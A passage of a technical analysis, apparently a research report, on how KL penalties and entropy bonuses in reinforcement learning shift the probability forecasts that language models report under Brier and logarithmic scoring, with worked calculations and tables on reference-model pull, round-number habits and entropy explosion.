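
For a KL penalty, let p₀ be the reference model's probability of "yes". The usual penalty, KL(p‖p₀), has the slope logit p − logit p₀. The equations keep their form, with β in place of α and this difference in place of logit p:

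Brier reward: p − q = −(β/2) · (logit p − logit p₀)
Logarithmic score: p − q = −β · p(1 − p) · (logit p − logit p₀)

The report now moves toward p₀, even when that makes the forecast more extreme.

For a belief of 90 percent, with the Brier reward and an entropy bonus of α = 0.1, the best report p satisfies p = 0.9 − 0.05 · logit p. Solving this by repeated substitution, starting from 0.9, gives p = 0.823, so the bonus lowers the best report by nearly 8 percentage points. With the logarithmic score, the same bonus lowers it by only about 2 points, to 0.879.

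A KL penalty can also compare the two models in the opposite order, as KL(p₀‖p), which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the trained model's. This version is less common in reinforcement learning, but a trainer who can read both probabilities can compute either one. Combined with the logarithmic score, it has an exact solution:

p = (q + βp₀)/(1 + β)

The best report is a weighted average of the belief and the reference model's probability. With β = 0.1, the reference model's probability has a weight of one eleventh.

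The solution is simple because the score and the penalty measure distance in the same way. *How to show a probabilistic model is better* (2015) explains that every proper score has its own divergence, which is the average score lost by reporting p when the belief is q. The divergence is KL(q‖p) for the logarithmic score and the squared distance for the Brier reward. When a penalty uses the score's own divergence, the curvature appears in both terms and cancels. Brier training with a penalty of β(p − p₀)² would give the same weighted average.

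The next table gives the best report when the belief is 90 percent and the reference model's probability is 60 percent. All values are calculated assuming complete optimization.

| Added term | Brier, coefficient 0.1 | Log, coefficient 0.1 | Brier, coefficient 0.005 | Log, coefficient 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | 82.3% | 87.9% | 89.5% | 89.9% |
| KL(p‖p₀) | 83.8% | 88.3% | 89.6% | 89.9% |
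| KL(p₀‖p) | 82.3% | 87.3% | 89.2% | 89.9% |

At a coefficient of 0.1, the bias under the Brier reward is large enough to matter to anyone who uses the forecasts. At 0.005, the entropy bonus and the usual KL penalty move the report by about half a point or less. A shift that small would be hard to find in a test on real events. Among events that happen 90 percent of the time, it takes about 3,600 outcomes to measure the frequency with a standard error of half a point. (The same coefficient acts more strongly on written forecasts, so these small shifts do not carry over to them.)

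A simulated environment can avoid the need for thousands of outcomes. Cheng and colleagues use one in which a chosen move goes ahead with a known probability and is otherwise replaced by a random other move. They can therefore calculate the exact probability that the move avoids a collision, and a trainer could compare the model's report with it directly. Their model reached the theoretical accuracy ceiling of about 75 percent, but accuracy is a poor test for this kind of bias because an entropy bonus never moves a report across 50 percent. The model's choice between "yes" and "no" stays the same even when the bonus shifts the probability by 8 points.

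A KL penalty can lead a model to call an event unlikely when its information makes the event slightly more likely than not. If the model believes the probability is 55 percent, the reference model puts it at 10 percent, and training uses the Brier reward with β = 0.1, the report that maximizes the penalized reward is 45 percent (calculated).

### Curvature near 0 and 100 percent

The logarithmic score has a curvature of 4 at 50 percent, 11 at 90 percent and 101 at 99 percent, while the Brier reward's curvature is 2 at every probability. Doubling the Brier reward would match the logarithmic score's curvature at 50 percent, but no fixed rescaling can make the two match near 0 and 100 percent.

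With an entropy bonus of α = 0.1, the best report for a belief of 99 percent is 88.7 percent under the Brier reward and 98.3 percent under the logarithmic score. Even if the event is certain, the best report is only 89 percent under the Brier reward, compared with 99.995 percent under the logarithmic score. All these figures are calculated.

Moving the forecast from 99 to 88.7 percent adds 0.030 to the entropy bonus. This is more than the 0.011 loss in expected Brier reward but less than the 0.085 loss in expected logarithmic score, so the move raises the total only under the Brier reward. The losses differ because the logarithmic score depends on ratios of probabilities, and the move raises the probability of "no" more than elevenfold, from 1 percent to 11.3 percent. The Brier loss depends on the difference of about 10 points, so it would be the same for a drop from 60 percent to 49.7.

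Trainers can combine the two scores, since the sum of two proper scores is proper and their curvatures add. Gan and colleagues' supervised loss adds cross-entropy (the negative logarithmic score) to the Brier score summed over answers. For a yes-or-no question, its curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)) + 4. Adding an entropy bonus with α = 0.1 to that loss would move a belief of 90 percent to 88.5 percent (calculated), a slightly smaller shift than under the logarithmic score alone. Antunes and colleagues also train on such a sum, and Cheng and colleagues train on a weighted average.

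These teams include the Brier score because the logarithmic score has no lower limit. The logarithmic score's high curvature limits the effect of a penalty, but it also means that a single confident mistake can lower the score a great deal. Antunes and colleagues note that the bounded Brier term keeps a few mislabeled examples from dominating training. In Gan and colleagues' tests, removing the term raised the calibration error only slightly, from 0.093 to 0.104, and barely changed accuracy. Deka found no training objective clearly better calibrated than cross-entropy once each model's probabilities had been adjusted on held-out data.

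A common way to limit that loss is to put a floor under the probability in the score. Ye and colleagues implement the logarithmic score as ln max(p(Y), 0.001), where p(Y) is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so no forecast can score below about −6.9. They prove that the floor makes the score improper. Suppose the model's belief in an event is 0.05 percent. If the event happens, reports of 0.05 percent and zero receive the same score. If it doesn't happen, zero scores slightly better, so the model does best by reporting zero.

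Their proof covers beliefs below the floor, but a report of zero also scores better on average than an honest report for beliefs above it, up to about 0.27 percent, or roughly e times the floor (calculated). For a belief of 0.2 percent, the honest report would score better than a report of zero if the event happened and slightly worse if it didn't, but the event is too rare for the gain to make up for the small, frequent loss. Likewise, the best report for any belief above about 99.73 percent is 100 percent.

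Tan and colleagues suggest clipping the stated confidence itself instead, to a range of 1/203 to 202/203 in one of their examples. They trace the idea to a "truncated logarithmic scoring system" from 1966. If the trainer clips the probability before scoring either outcome, a report of zero receives the same score as a report of 1/203 whether or not the event happens. No report has a better expected score than an honest one, but all reports below the lower limit score the same, so the model has no reason to distinguish between them. This makes the score proper but not strictly proper. In their main experiments, Ye and colleagues used the Brier reward, which needs neither a floor nor clipping.

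## How a KL penalty pulls written forecasts toward the reference model

Training can adjust a directly scored probability continuously, for example from 70 to 71 percent, but it can change a written forecast only by making strings such as "0.70" or "0.71" more or less likely. The KL penalty applies to the whole distribution over these strings, so a coefficient too small to matter for a directly scored probability can move a written forecast by several percentage points.

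### The best policy over written numbers

Suppose the model writes only a number, without reasoning, and let ref(p) be the probability that the reference model writes p. If the belief is q, writing p earns an expected Brier reward of

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

As with single answers, the best penalized policy is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled. For this reward,

π*(p) ∝ ref(p) · exp[−(p − q)²/β] · exp[−q(1 − q)/β]

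where the asterisk marks the best policy and ∝ means "proportional to". The last factor is the same for every p, so it disappears in the rescaling:

π*(p) ∝ ref(p) · exp[−(p − q)²/β]

The factor ref(p) reflects which numbers the reference model tends to write for this question. The exponential factor is a bell curve centered on the belief. A bell curve with variance v has the form exp[−(p − q)²/(2v)], so this one has variance β/2. With β = 0.005, its standard deviation is 0.05. The curve then gives a number 5 points from the belief 61 percent of the weight it gives the belief itself, a number 10 points away 14 percent, and a number 20 points away 0.03 percent.

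We can check the bell curve against the two-answer model of the iPhone question, in which the belief was 85 percent, β was 0.0144, and the reference model wrote "0.65" 80 percent of the time. The bell curve multiplies that share by exp(−0.04/0.0144), or 0.062, which leaves 0.050 for "0.65" and 0.200 for "0.85". After rescaling, the trained model writes "0.85" 80 percent of the time, the same result as before.

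The formula also covers a model that reasons before it writes a number. Two responses that end in the same number have the same expected reward, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* points out that responses with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model. The best policy thus changes how often each number appears, but not the mix of reasoning that leads to it. In this case ref(p) is the share of all the reference model's answers that end in p, whatever the reasoning. (The belief must be the same for every line of reasoning, which may not be true if the model searches and finds different articles each time.)

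Real training may not reach this optimum, but a toy test in the same paper agrees with the formula. The test ran GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, on a problem with 100 possible actions, where actions in two separate regions earned the same reward. With any positive β, GRPO kept choosing actions from both regions.

Juneja and colleagues prove that the optimal policy under a KL penalty assigns some probability to every response the reference model might produce, so the trained model keeps sampling some forecasts that are worse than the one matching its belief.

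### The reference weight

For a reference model whose answers to a question form a bell curve, the average report has a simple formula. Let m be the average of those answers and s their standard deviation, the report spread. The best policy is then proportional to

exp[−(p − m)²/(2s²)] · exp[−(p − q)²/β]

The product of two bell curves is another bell curve, and its average is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives

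(m − p)/s² + 2(q − p)/β = 0

Multiplying by βs² and solving for p gives the average report:

q + w(m − q), where w = β/(β + 2s²)

The penalty moves the trained model's average answer from the belief toward the reference model's average, and the reference weight w is the fraction of that distance it moves. The trained model's answers have variance ws², which is less than the reference model's variance, s².

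In the iPhone example, the belief is 0.85 and the reference model averages 0.65. With s = 0.10 and β = 0.005, w is 0.005/0.025, or 20 percent, so the average report moves a fifth of the way from the belief toward the reference average, to 0.81. This bias of 0.04 lowers the expected Brier reward by 0.0016. The trained model's answers also scatter around 0.81 with a variance of 0.002, which lowers the expected reward by another 0.002. Averaging many answers would remove the loss from scatter but not the loss from bias.

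Training still removes most of the reference model's loss, of which 0.04 came from bias and 0.01 from scatter. The average forecast stops at 0.81 because moving it up to 0.85 with the same scatter would raise the expected score by only 0.0016 while raising the penalty by 0.0036.

The table gives calculated reference weights for three report spreads. β is the strength of the penalty relative to the raw Brier reward. This strength can differ from the coefficient in a training configuration.

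| β | s = 0.07 | s = 0.10 | s = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.005 | 34% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.04 | 80% | 67% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 83% | 69% |

Published results allow a rough estimate of a realistic spread. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model researches and forecasts each question ten times. A single forecast had an average squared error of 0.1182, and the mean of ten had 0.1140, a difference of 0.0042. If the ten forecasts vary independently, averaging removes nine tenths of their variance, so the variance is 0.0042/0.9 and the spread, its square root, is about 0.07. Another table in the report gives 0.1199 for a single forecast, which would make the spread 0.08. Each run did its own searching, so part of this variation comes from different articles, and a model that always received the same news might vary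 less.

A Bayesian statistician would use the same weights to combine a prior estimate m, with variance s², and a measurement q, with error variance β/2. This fits Korbak's interpretation of the reference model as a prior. But q is the model's belief, which already includes everything the model's information implies about the event. Treating it as a noisy measurement gives weight to an older estimate that adds no information.

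The logarithmic score leads to a similar formula. The bell curve becomes p^(q/β) · (1 − p)^((1 − q)/β), and a convenient choice for the reference model is a beta distribution, a family of curves confined to the range from 0 to 1. The average report is again q + w(m − q), now with

w = n/(n + 1/β), where n = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

The average report weights the reference model as if it were n past cases and the belief as if it were 1/β cases. In the iPhone example, these are about 22 and 200, so the reference model's weight w is 10 percent and the average report is 83 percent. The pull in this example is half as large under the logarithmic score as under the Brier reward, because the logarithmic score penalizes the same errors more heavily.

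### Why a narrow reference model pulls harder

If the trainer scored the probability of "yes" directly, with the same belief (85 percent), reference probability (65 percent) and β (0.005), the best report would be 84.7 percent, a shift of 0.3 points instead of 4.

The difference comes from how much each kind of policy has to change. Raising a directly scored probability from 65 to 75 percent gives a KL divergence of only 0.023, because the model still outputs both "yes" and "no" fairly often. Raising the average written forecast by the same 10 points, when the forecasts have a spread of 0.10, gives a divergence of 0.5. The reference model rarely wrote numbers near 0.75, so making them common incurs a large penalty.

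Shifting a written forecast by d without changing its spread s produces a KL divergence of d²/(2s²). Shifting a directly scored probability p by a small d produces a divergence of about d²/(2p(1 − p)), the same as for a written forecast with a spread of √(p(1 − p)). At 65 percent that spread would be 0.48, far wider than the roughly 0.07 implied by Alur and colleagues' results. When β is small compared with s², halving the spread roughly quadruples the reference weight w. If the reference model writes the same number every time, w is 100 percent and any positive β prevents the forecast from changing.

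This problem also arises outside language modeling. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied reference policies learned from examples of expert behavior. The researchers fixed a reference policy's average actions, which achieved 60 percent of the best performance, and changed only its variance. As the variance approached zero, the KL terms and the training gradients exploded, and learning slowed or failed even when the average actions were accurate.

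A model's answers may have a narrow spread because the evidence is clear or because the model repeats the same mistake. Suppose the belief is 85 percent, the reference model's answers average 95 percent, and β = 0.005. The trained model's average is 86 percent if the reference model's answers have a spread of 0.15, but 92 percent if the spread is 0.03. The penalty therefore preserves the most error on questions where the reference model is wrong in the same way every time.

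### Inherited miscalibration

Rearranging the formula for the average report gives

average report − q = w(m − q)

The left side is the trained model's average error, and m − q is the reference model's. A share w of the reference model's error on each question therefore remains after training. When the remaining errors are systematic across questions, the trained model inherits miscalibration from the reference model. Collecting more forecasting questions does not remove this miscalibration, because the policy that maximizes the penalized reward is itself miscalibrated.

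What the inherited errors look like depends on the reference model. The table uses invented reference models and a weight of 20 percent.

| Reference model's habit | Belief | Reference average | Trained average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 85% | 60% | 80% | Underconfidence |
| Overstates likely events | 85% | 95% | 87% | Overconfidence |
| Adds 15 points to every event of one kind | 10% | 25% | 13% | Base-rate error |
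| Adds 15 points to every event of one kind | 70% | 85% | 73% | Base-rate error |

In the last two rows, the reference model overestimates the frequency of some kind of event, such as court cases ending in a settlement, by 15 points. The trained model's forecasts are still three points too high. This error moves forecasts for unlikely events toward 50 percent and forecasts for likely events away from it, so a trainer who looked only at unlikely events could mistake it for hedging.

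A KL penalty causes hedging only where the reference model's average forecast is closer to 50 percent than the trained model's belief is. Hedging can occur even if the reference model is perfectly calibrated. For example, a reference model that knows little about individual cases might average 30 percent on every question in a category where 30 percent of the events happen. Training then teaches the model to tell the cases apart. With a weight of 20 percent on the reference average, a belief of 85 percent becomes a report of 74, a belief of 10 becomes 14, and a belief of 40 becomes 38. All three reports move toward the category's 30 percent base rate, and the last one moves away from 50 percent.

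The size of the error can vary as well as its direction, even at a single β, because w depends on the spread of the reference model's reports. If those reports vary little for likely events and widely for uncertain ones, the trained model inherits a larger share of the reference model's error on the likely events. Its calibration plot could then look almost perfect near 50 percent and poor near 100 percent.

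The formula for w can fail if the reference model's answers form two clusters. Suppose the belief is 0.80. In the reference model, 70 percent of answers omit a key fact and give forecasts around 0.60, while the other 30 percent include it and give forecasts around 0.90. Each cluster has a spread of 0.03. The reference average is 0.69, below the belief, but with β = 0.005 the exact calculation gives an average trained forecast of 0.87, above the belief. Training nearly eliminates the lower cluster because it is twice as far from the belief as the upper one, and the KL penalty then pulls the remaining answers toward 0.90.

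*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes the same limitation for OAPL, a method whose target is also the reference model multiplied by an exponential factor. Such a target can only preserve or reweight clusters the reference model already has. In the example, the trained model would do best to write numbers around 0.80, but neither cluster contains many such numbers.

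### How models forecast before training

Whether the penalty leads to hedging depends on the reference model's own forecasts. Studies disagree about which way models without special forecasting training err in their forecasts.

In the best-known account of hedging, Alur and colleagues say that language models often report about 60 percent when the true probability is about 85 percent. They suspect that training on human preferences causes this. If the reference model hedged this way, the trained model would report 80 percent under the 20 percent weight used above.

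The published examples show much smaller adjustments. One question asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-meter freestyle world record a month later. OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that the record's 14-year survival suggested a probability above 99 percent, then lowered its forecast from 98 to 97 percent to allow for unknown risks. On whether a corporate bond index would rise within a month, o3 lowered its forecast from 62 to 60 percent.

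Their statistical evidence is stronger but has another possible explanation. They averaged ten forecasts per question and then multiplied the log-odds by √3 (about 1.73), which turns 73 percent into 85. This improved the average squared error from 0.1140 to 0.1076, so the averages had been too close to 50 percent. But averaging alone can cause this, for example when only some of the runs find the decisive article. The best multiplier for forecasts by human superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, was almost the same, at 1.72. The improvement therefore does not show that the model's individual forecasts are too close to 50 percent.

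Other tests found that models were overconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) evaluated models on 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average squared error of 0.227, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) summarizes the evidence from 300 Kalshi questions as showing systematic overconfidence, with most models doing worse than a forecaster who always gives the base rate. A KL penalty toward an overconfident reference model would make the trained model's forecasts too extreme.

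The same model can err in both directions, depending on the prompt. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that most models were overconfident about likely events, and that Qwen-32B was close to certain about events that happened only half the time. When the prompt asked for the forecast in the form of a story, two Claude Sonnet models gave 50 percent to events that happened 80 percent of the time. If the reference model's forecast had a weight of 20 percent, the Qwen error would turn a belief of 50 percent into a report of about 60 percent, and the Claude error would turn a belief of 80 percent into a report of 74 percent. A trainer who measures the reference model's bias should therefore use the same prompt as in training.

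Some models showed little bias to inherit. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which also drew its questions from prediction markets, every model selected for comparison was better calibrated than the market prices. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, found DeepSeek R1 clearly miscalibrated only between 60 and 70 percent. A fifth of its forecasts fell in that range, and about half of those events happened. If R1 were the reference model and this error of roughly 15 points applied to its average reports, a weight of 20 percent on the reference model would turn a belief of 50 percent into a report of 53 percent.

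These studies do not give m directly, because m is the average of many forecasts for the same question, and a calibration plot usually groups questions by a single sampled forecast. The group at 95 percent includes some questions for which the model happened to write a higher number than it usually would, so the plot makes the model's average forecasts look more extreme than they are. To predict the effect of a penalty, a trainer would have to sample the reference model repeatedly on each question and compare the average forecasts with the outcomes.

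### Round numbers

Real reference models also depart from a smooth bell curve by strongly preferring round numbers, as people do. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews research on how speakers use numbers and notes that people treat multiples of five as approximate. Someone may say 50 for 52, but saying 52 for 50 can seem misleading because it implies precision. People also choose round numbers to show that they are not committed to an exact value. Language models may have picked up the habit from the human-written text they learn from.

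Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, measured how often language models state their confidence in round numbers. They asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Between 89 and 97 percent of the stated numbers were multiples of five. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common accounted for 78 to 92 percent of its answers. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, where fewer than a fifth of the permitted numbers are multiples of five, models still gave multiples of five at least 58 percent of the time.

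Most of these tests used each model's most likely answer. With ordinary random sampling, which is closer to how a model behaves in training, GPT-5.2 still chose multiples of five 88 percent of the time on the general-knowledge questions. The scale has 21 multiples of five and 80 other numbers, so the model chose each multiple of five, on average, about 28 times as often as each other number.

A KL penalty makes such habits hard to change because neighboring numbers earn almost the same reward. Suppose the belief is 73 percent and the reference model writes "0.75" 300 times as often as "0.73". The trained model's ratio is

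π*(0.73)/π*(0.75) = (1/300) · exp(0.02²/β)

For "0.73" to be the more common answer, 0.0004/β must exceed ln 300, or 5.7, so β must be below about 0.00007. With β = 0.005, the trained model writes "0.75" 277 times as often as "0.73". The reference model's exact ratio matters little because only its logarithm enters the calculation. With the average ratio of 28 from GPT-5.2, the threshold for β rises only to 0.00012.

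Tan and colleagues prove that if a model may use only a fixed list of probabilities, a proper score favors the true probability if it is on the list, and otherwise one of the two listed values on either side of it. With the Brier reward alone, the best choice is the nearest listed value, so a model that believes 73 percent and chooses from whole percentages should write "0.73". Adding the KL penalty can make "0.75" its most common answer, even though "0.74" is closer and also on the list.

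If the reference model only ever wrote multiples of 0.05, the trained model could write only those too, because the KL penalty for any other number would be infinite. Tan and colleagues' result would then apply to just those multiples, and as β approached zero the model would always write "0.75".

Rounding by itself lowers the expected Brier reward only slightly. Writing 0.75 for a belief of 0.73 lowers it by 0.0004, and rounding to the nearest multiple of five percentage points never lowers it by more than 0.000625. Rounding matters more near 0 and 100 percent, where a model that rounds gives the same forecast for events with probabilities of 1 percent and 0.1 percent.

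A preference for one particular round number can do more damage. In Tan and colleagues' result the error is never larger than the gap between neighboring values on the list, but a KL penalty has no such limit. If the reference model writes a favorite number R times as often as the correct one, and the two differ by d, the favorite stays ahead whenever

β > d²/ln R

GPT-5.2 gave its confidence as 95 in 42 percent of Dai and Wang's cases, and 85 percent of those answers were right. Suppose a reference model with this habit writes "0.95" 20 times as often as "0.85" when the belief is 85 percent (the ratio is invented). Then "0.95" remains more common than "0.85" unless β is below 0.0033. Dai and Wang measured confidence in answers to test questions, so the most common numbers may be different in forecasts of future events.

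Random sampling partly corrects for rounding. Suppose the reference model writes only multiples of 0.05, all equally often, and the trained model's belief is 73 percent. With β = 0.005, the trained model writes "0.75" 37 percent of the time, "0.70" 33 percent of the time, and other multiples less often. It never writes "0.73", but its answers average 0.730.

One can estimate such an average without many samples. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes using the probabilities the model assigns to each possible digit. The method adds ten times the expected first digit to the expected second digit, which gives a continuous estimate instead of a few round numbers. Strictly, the probabilities for the second digit should depend on the first, as the paper acknowledges. The estimate also uses only one chain of reasoning,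 so it misses variation between chains.

Models also keep writing round numbers after reinforcement learning. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to state their confidence and added two rewards to stop them from clustering on multiples of 0.05 such as 0.8 and 0.9. One reward favors parts of the scale that the model has used too little, and the other favors numbers that differ from those it gave for other questions. The two researchers wanted to rank answers by reliability, which requires fine distinctions between high confidences. Trainers who want calibrated probabilities have reason to be careful with such rewards, because the rewards depend on the number the model writes and can shift the best report, as a KL penalty does.

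## When an entropy bonus pushes forecasts toward 50 percent

An entropy bonus pushes a directly scored probability toward 50 percent, because the reported number is also the policy, and the policy's entropy is highest at 50 percent. For a written forecast, the bonus rewards uncertainty about which string the model will write, not about the event. A model that always writes "0.50" therefore receives no bonus. A model that writes "0.93", "0.95" and "0.97" equally often has an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10, and receives α times that.

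### The best policy for written numbers

Suppose again that the model writes only a number, now with an entropy bonus and no KL penalty. Because the bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a uniform reference, the earlier formula still applies, with ref(p) constant and α in place of β. Each response's probability is then proportional to exp(reward/α), a result that *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also derives for models trained on human preferences. With the Brier reward, this gives

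π*(p) ∝ exp[−(p − q)²/α], for p between 0 and 1

This bell curve has variance α/2, peaks at the belief, and is truncated at 0 and 1. The formula assumes that the model can write any number on a fine, evenly spaced scale and has only one way to write each.

The most likely report therefore equals the belief, however large α is. The average report also equals the belief as long as the curve fits between 0 and 100 percent. With α = 0.001, the curve has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so a belief of 70 percent produces reports that average 70 percent and mostly fall between 66 and 74 percent.

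The average report shifts when the end of the scale cuts off part of the curve. If the belief is 95 percent, a report can be 10 or 20 points too low but at most 5 points too high, so the average falls below 95 percent. The table gives calculated averages.

| Belief | α = 0.001 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 66% |
| 85% | 85% | 84.7% | 76% |
| 95% | 94.9% | 92% | 80% |
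| 99% | 97.8% | 94% | 82% |

Turtel and colleagues set their entropy bonus coefficient to 0.001. Taken at face value, that would lower the average report by less than a tenth of a percentage point for a belief of 95 percent and by about 1.2 points for a belief of 99 percent. Shifts of 10 points or more require a coefficient around a hundred times larger.

The average moves toward 50 percent only because 50 is the middle of the scale. If the prompt allowed only reports between 0 and 20 percent, the same bonus would move the average toward 10 percent.

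### Scatter, a shifted average and hedging

An entropy bonus can scatter written forecasts around the belief and shift their average without pulling every forecast toward 50 percent. With a belief of 95 percent and α = 0.01, the average written report is 92 percent, but about a third of the reports are above 95. A directly scored probability with the same belief and coefficient would be 93.7 percent every time.

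In this example, the expected Brier reward falls by 0.0036. The shift in the average accounts for 0.0008 of that, and scatter accounts for the rest. For beliefs far from 0 and 100 percent, scatter accounts for the whole fall, which is α/2.

Scatter can even make a model look overconfident. Suppose α = 0.01 and the model's beliefs are calibrated and follow a bell curve around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points. When this model reports 80 percent, its belief is usually a little lower, because beliefs below 80 percent are more common than beliefs above it. Events given 80 percent therefore happen about 77 percent of the time (calculated). A trainer who looked only at this part of a calibration plot would conclude that the model is overconfident, although its average report on each of these questions almost exactly matches its belief.

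### An entropy bonus on top of a KL penalty

Turtel and colleagues combined the entropy bonus with a KL penalty whose initial coefficient was 0.005. The combination is older than language-model forecasting, and Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021), in *Geometric Value Iteration*, analyze policies that maximize value with both terms. Since a KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus, the total coefficient on entropy is α + β, and the best policy is

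π*(p) ∝ ref(p)^(β/(α+β)) · exp[−(p − q)²/(α + β)]

Slocum and colleagues derive the general form of this result, writing α + β as a single symbol. The best policy with the bonus is the best policy under the KL penalty alone, with its probabilities raised to the power β/(α + β) and rescaled to sum to 1. Adding the bonus is therefore equivalent to sampling from the KL-penalized model at a temperature of 1 + α/β, which makes unlikely responses more common. With α = 0.001 and β = 0.005, the temperature is 1.2.

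If the reference model's answers form a bell curve with average m and spread s, the entropy bonus doesn't change the average report, which is still q + w(m − q) with w = β/(β + 2s²). The bonus multiplies the variance of the reports by 1 + α/β. In the iPhone example with β = 0.005 and s = 0.10, an entropy bonus of 0.001 leaves the average report at 81 percent and raises the standard deviation from 4.5 to 4.9 percentage points. A trainer therefore cannot use an entropy bonus to offset the pull of a bell-shaped reference model, except where the limits at 0 and 100 percent affect the reports.

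The bonus does weaken the reference model's preference for round numbers. In the earlier example of a 73 percent belief, the KL-penalized model writes "0.75" 277 times as often as "0.73". Adding the bonus lowers this ratio to 108, but "0.75" remains more common. No entropy bonus can reverse the order, because it raises all probabilities to the same positive power, which preserves their ranking.

This kind of temperature applies to whole responses, whereas ordinary sampling temperature applies to each token separately and can change which responses are most likely. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a story sampled at an ordinary temperature of 1.4 broke down into code fragments and stray words, while a model trained for a whole-response temperature of 2 still wrote readable stories. They also note that entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning are usually orders of magnitude smaller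 than the ones they studied.

### The bonus counts strings

Real models can write the same probability in several ways, and the entropy bonus treats "0.7", "0.70" and "70%" as different responses. Let k(p) be the number of strings that express p. The total probability of reporting p is then proportional to

k(p) · exp[−(p − q)²/α]

Under an entropy bonus, the number of ways to write a probability biases forecasts, just as the reference model's tendencies do under a KL penalty. If the scorer accepts one, two or three decimals, there are three ways to write 70 percent ("0.7", "0.70" and "0.700") but only two ways to write 73 percent. With a belief of 73 percent and α = 0.01, "0.73" and "0.730" are the two most common strings, yet the model reports 70 percent more often than 73 percent when all spellings are counted. This happens whenever α exceeds 0.0022 (calculated). If the scorer also accepted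 odds such as "1 in 40", the many ways of writing small probabilities would pull the average forecast toward zero.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* distinguishes the average entropy per token, the entropy of the whole response, and the entropy of the extracted answers. The usual bonus uses one of the first two, but only the third would treat different ways of writing 70 percent as the same answer.

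When a model reasons before it answers, nearly all the available entropy is in the reasoning. A choice among 101 whole percentages has at most 4.6 nats of entropy, while a thousand tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 152,000 have about 11,900. If the trainer sums entropy over tokens, random text would receive a bonus of 11.9 even at α = 0.001, while the best and worst possible Brier rewards differ by only 1. If the trainer averages over tokens, the bonus for the same text would be 0.012. Averaging also shrinks the bonus for varying the final number, so the bell curve above, which uses the full α, applies only when entropy is summed.

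Random reasoning can leave the model with less evidence and so a less informed belief, as a KL penalty can on unfamiliar queries. Even if the model has the evidence, it may fail to use it when its reasoning is garbled. Suppose a model can normally distinguish events that have a 90 percent probability from equally common events that have a 10 percent probability. If it loses track of the evidence in a fifth of its answers, the best report in those answers is 50 percent, and its average report for the likelier events falls from 90 to 82 percent. The 50 percent reports are calibrated, since half of those events happen, but they don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. This would look like hedging to a reader, and changing how the model writes its final number would not fix it.

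### Why a fixed coefficient is hard to set

Researchers who train models on mathematics, code and search tasks have repeatedly found a fixed entropy bonus unstable. They add it to prevent "entropy collapse", in which the model starts giving nearly the same response every time. When the bonus is too strong, entropy rises out of control, which they call an "entropy explosion".

A small increase in the coefficient can make a harmless entropy bonus destructive. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Entropy did not explode with a coefficient of 0.001, but it exploded by step 40 when the coefficient was 0.005. The probabilities for the first token became almost uniform over the vocabulary, and coherent solutions turned into meaningless text.

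The right coefficient also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that a stronger bonus improved accuracy on competition problems but reduced it on grade-school problems. At a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both and responses became much longer. In *Magistral* (2025), a report from Mistral, the entropy of a 3-billion-parameter model fell when it was trained on mathematics alone, but grew excessively when it was trained with the same coefficient on a mixture of mathematics and code.

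Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar problem with a search agent and concludes that a global entropy bonus has no stable setting. With a large bonus, the agent produced incoherent noise. With a smaller one, Verma reports in a chapter that collapse returned, but contradicts this in an appendix that lists a slower explosion. The conclusion seems too strong given Jiang and colleagues' stable run at 0.001. But that kind of stability gained them little, since average accuracy over five mathematics tests was 44.5 percent with an ordinary entropy bonus and 44.2 percent without one.

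Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, attribute the instability to the large vocabulary and long reasoning. In one model with 152,064 tokens, typically fewer than five had a probability above one in a million at any given step. At every step, the bonus favors spreading probability over all the others, and any unlikely token that gets sampled affects everything the model writes after it. Their measure of this pressure adds up the logarithmic factor for every unlikely token but ignores how slowly training changes very small probabilities. It therefore shows the direction in which the bonus pushes but not how fast a model will move, as they partly acknowledge.

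The best-policy formula does not explain these explosions either. Jiang and colleagues averaged entropy over tokens, so with a coefficient of 0.005, even completely random text would earn a bonus of only about 0.06, while a correct answer earned 1. Under their stated objective, a model that can solve a fair share of the problems would score lower by writing gibberish. The explosions more likely result from how training unfolds. The bonus pushes toward randomness in every update, but the reward gives no direction when all the sampled answers to a question score the same. Once early tokens become random, the later ones do too.

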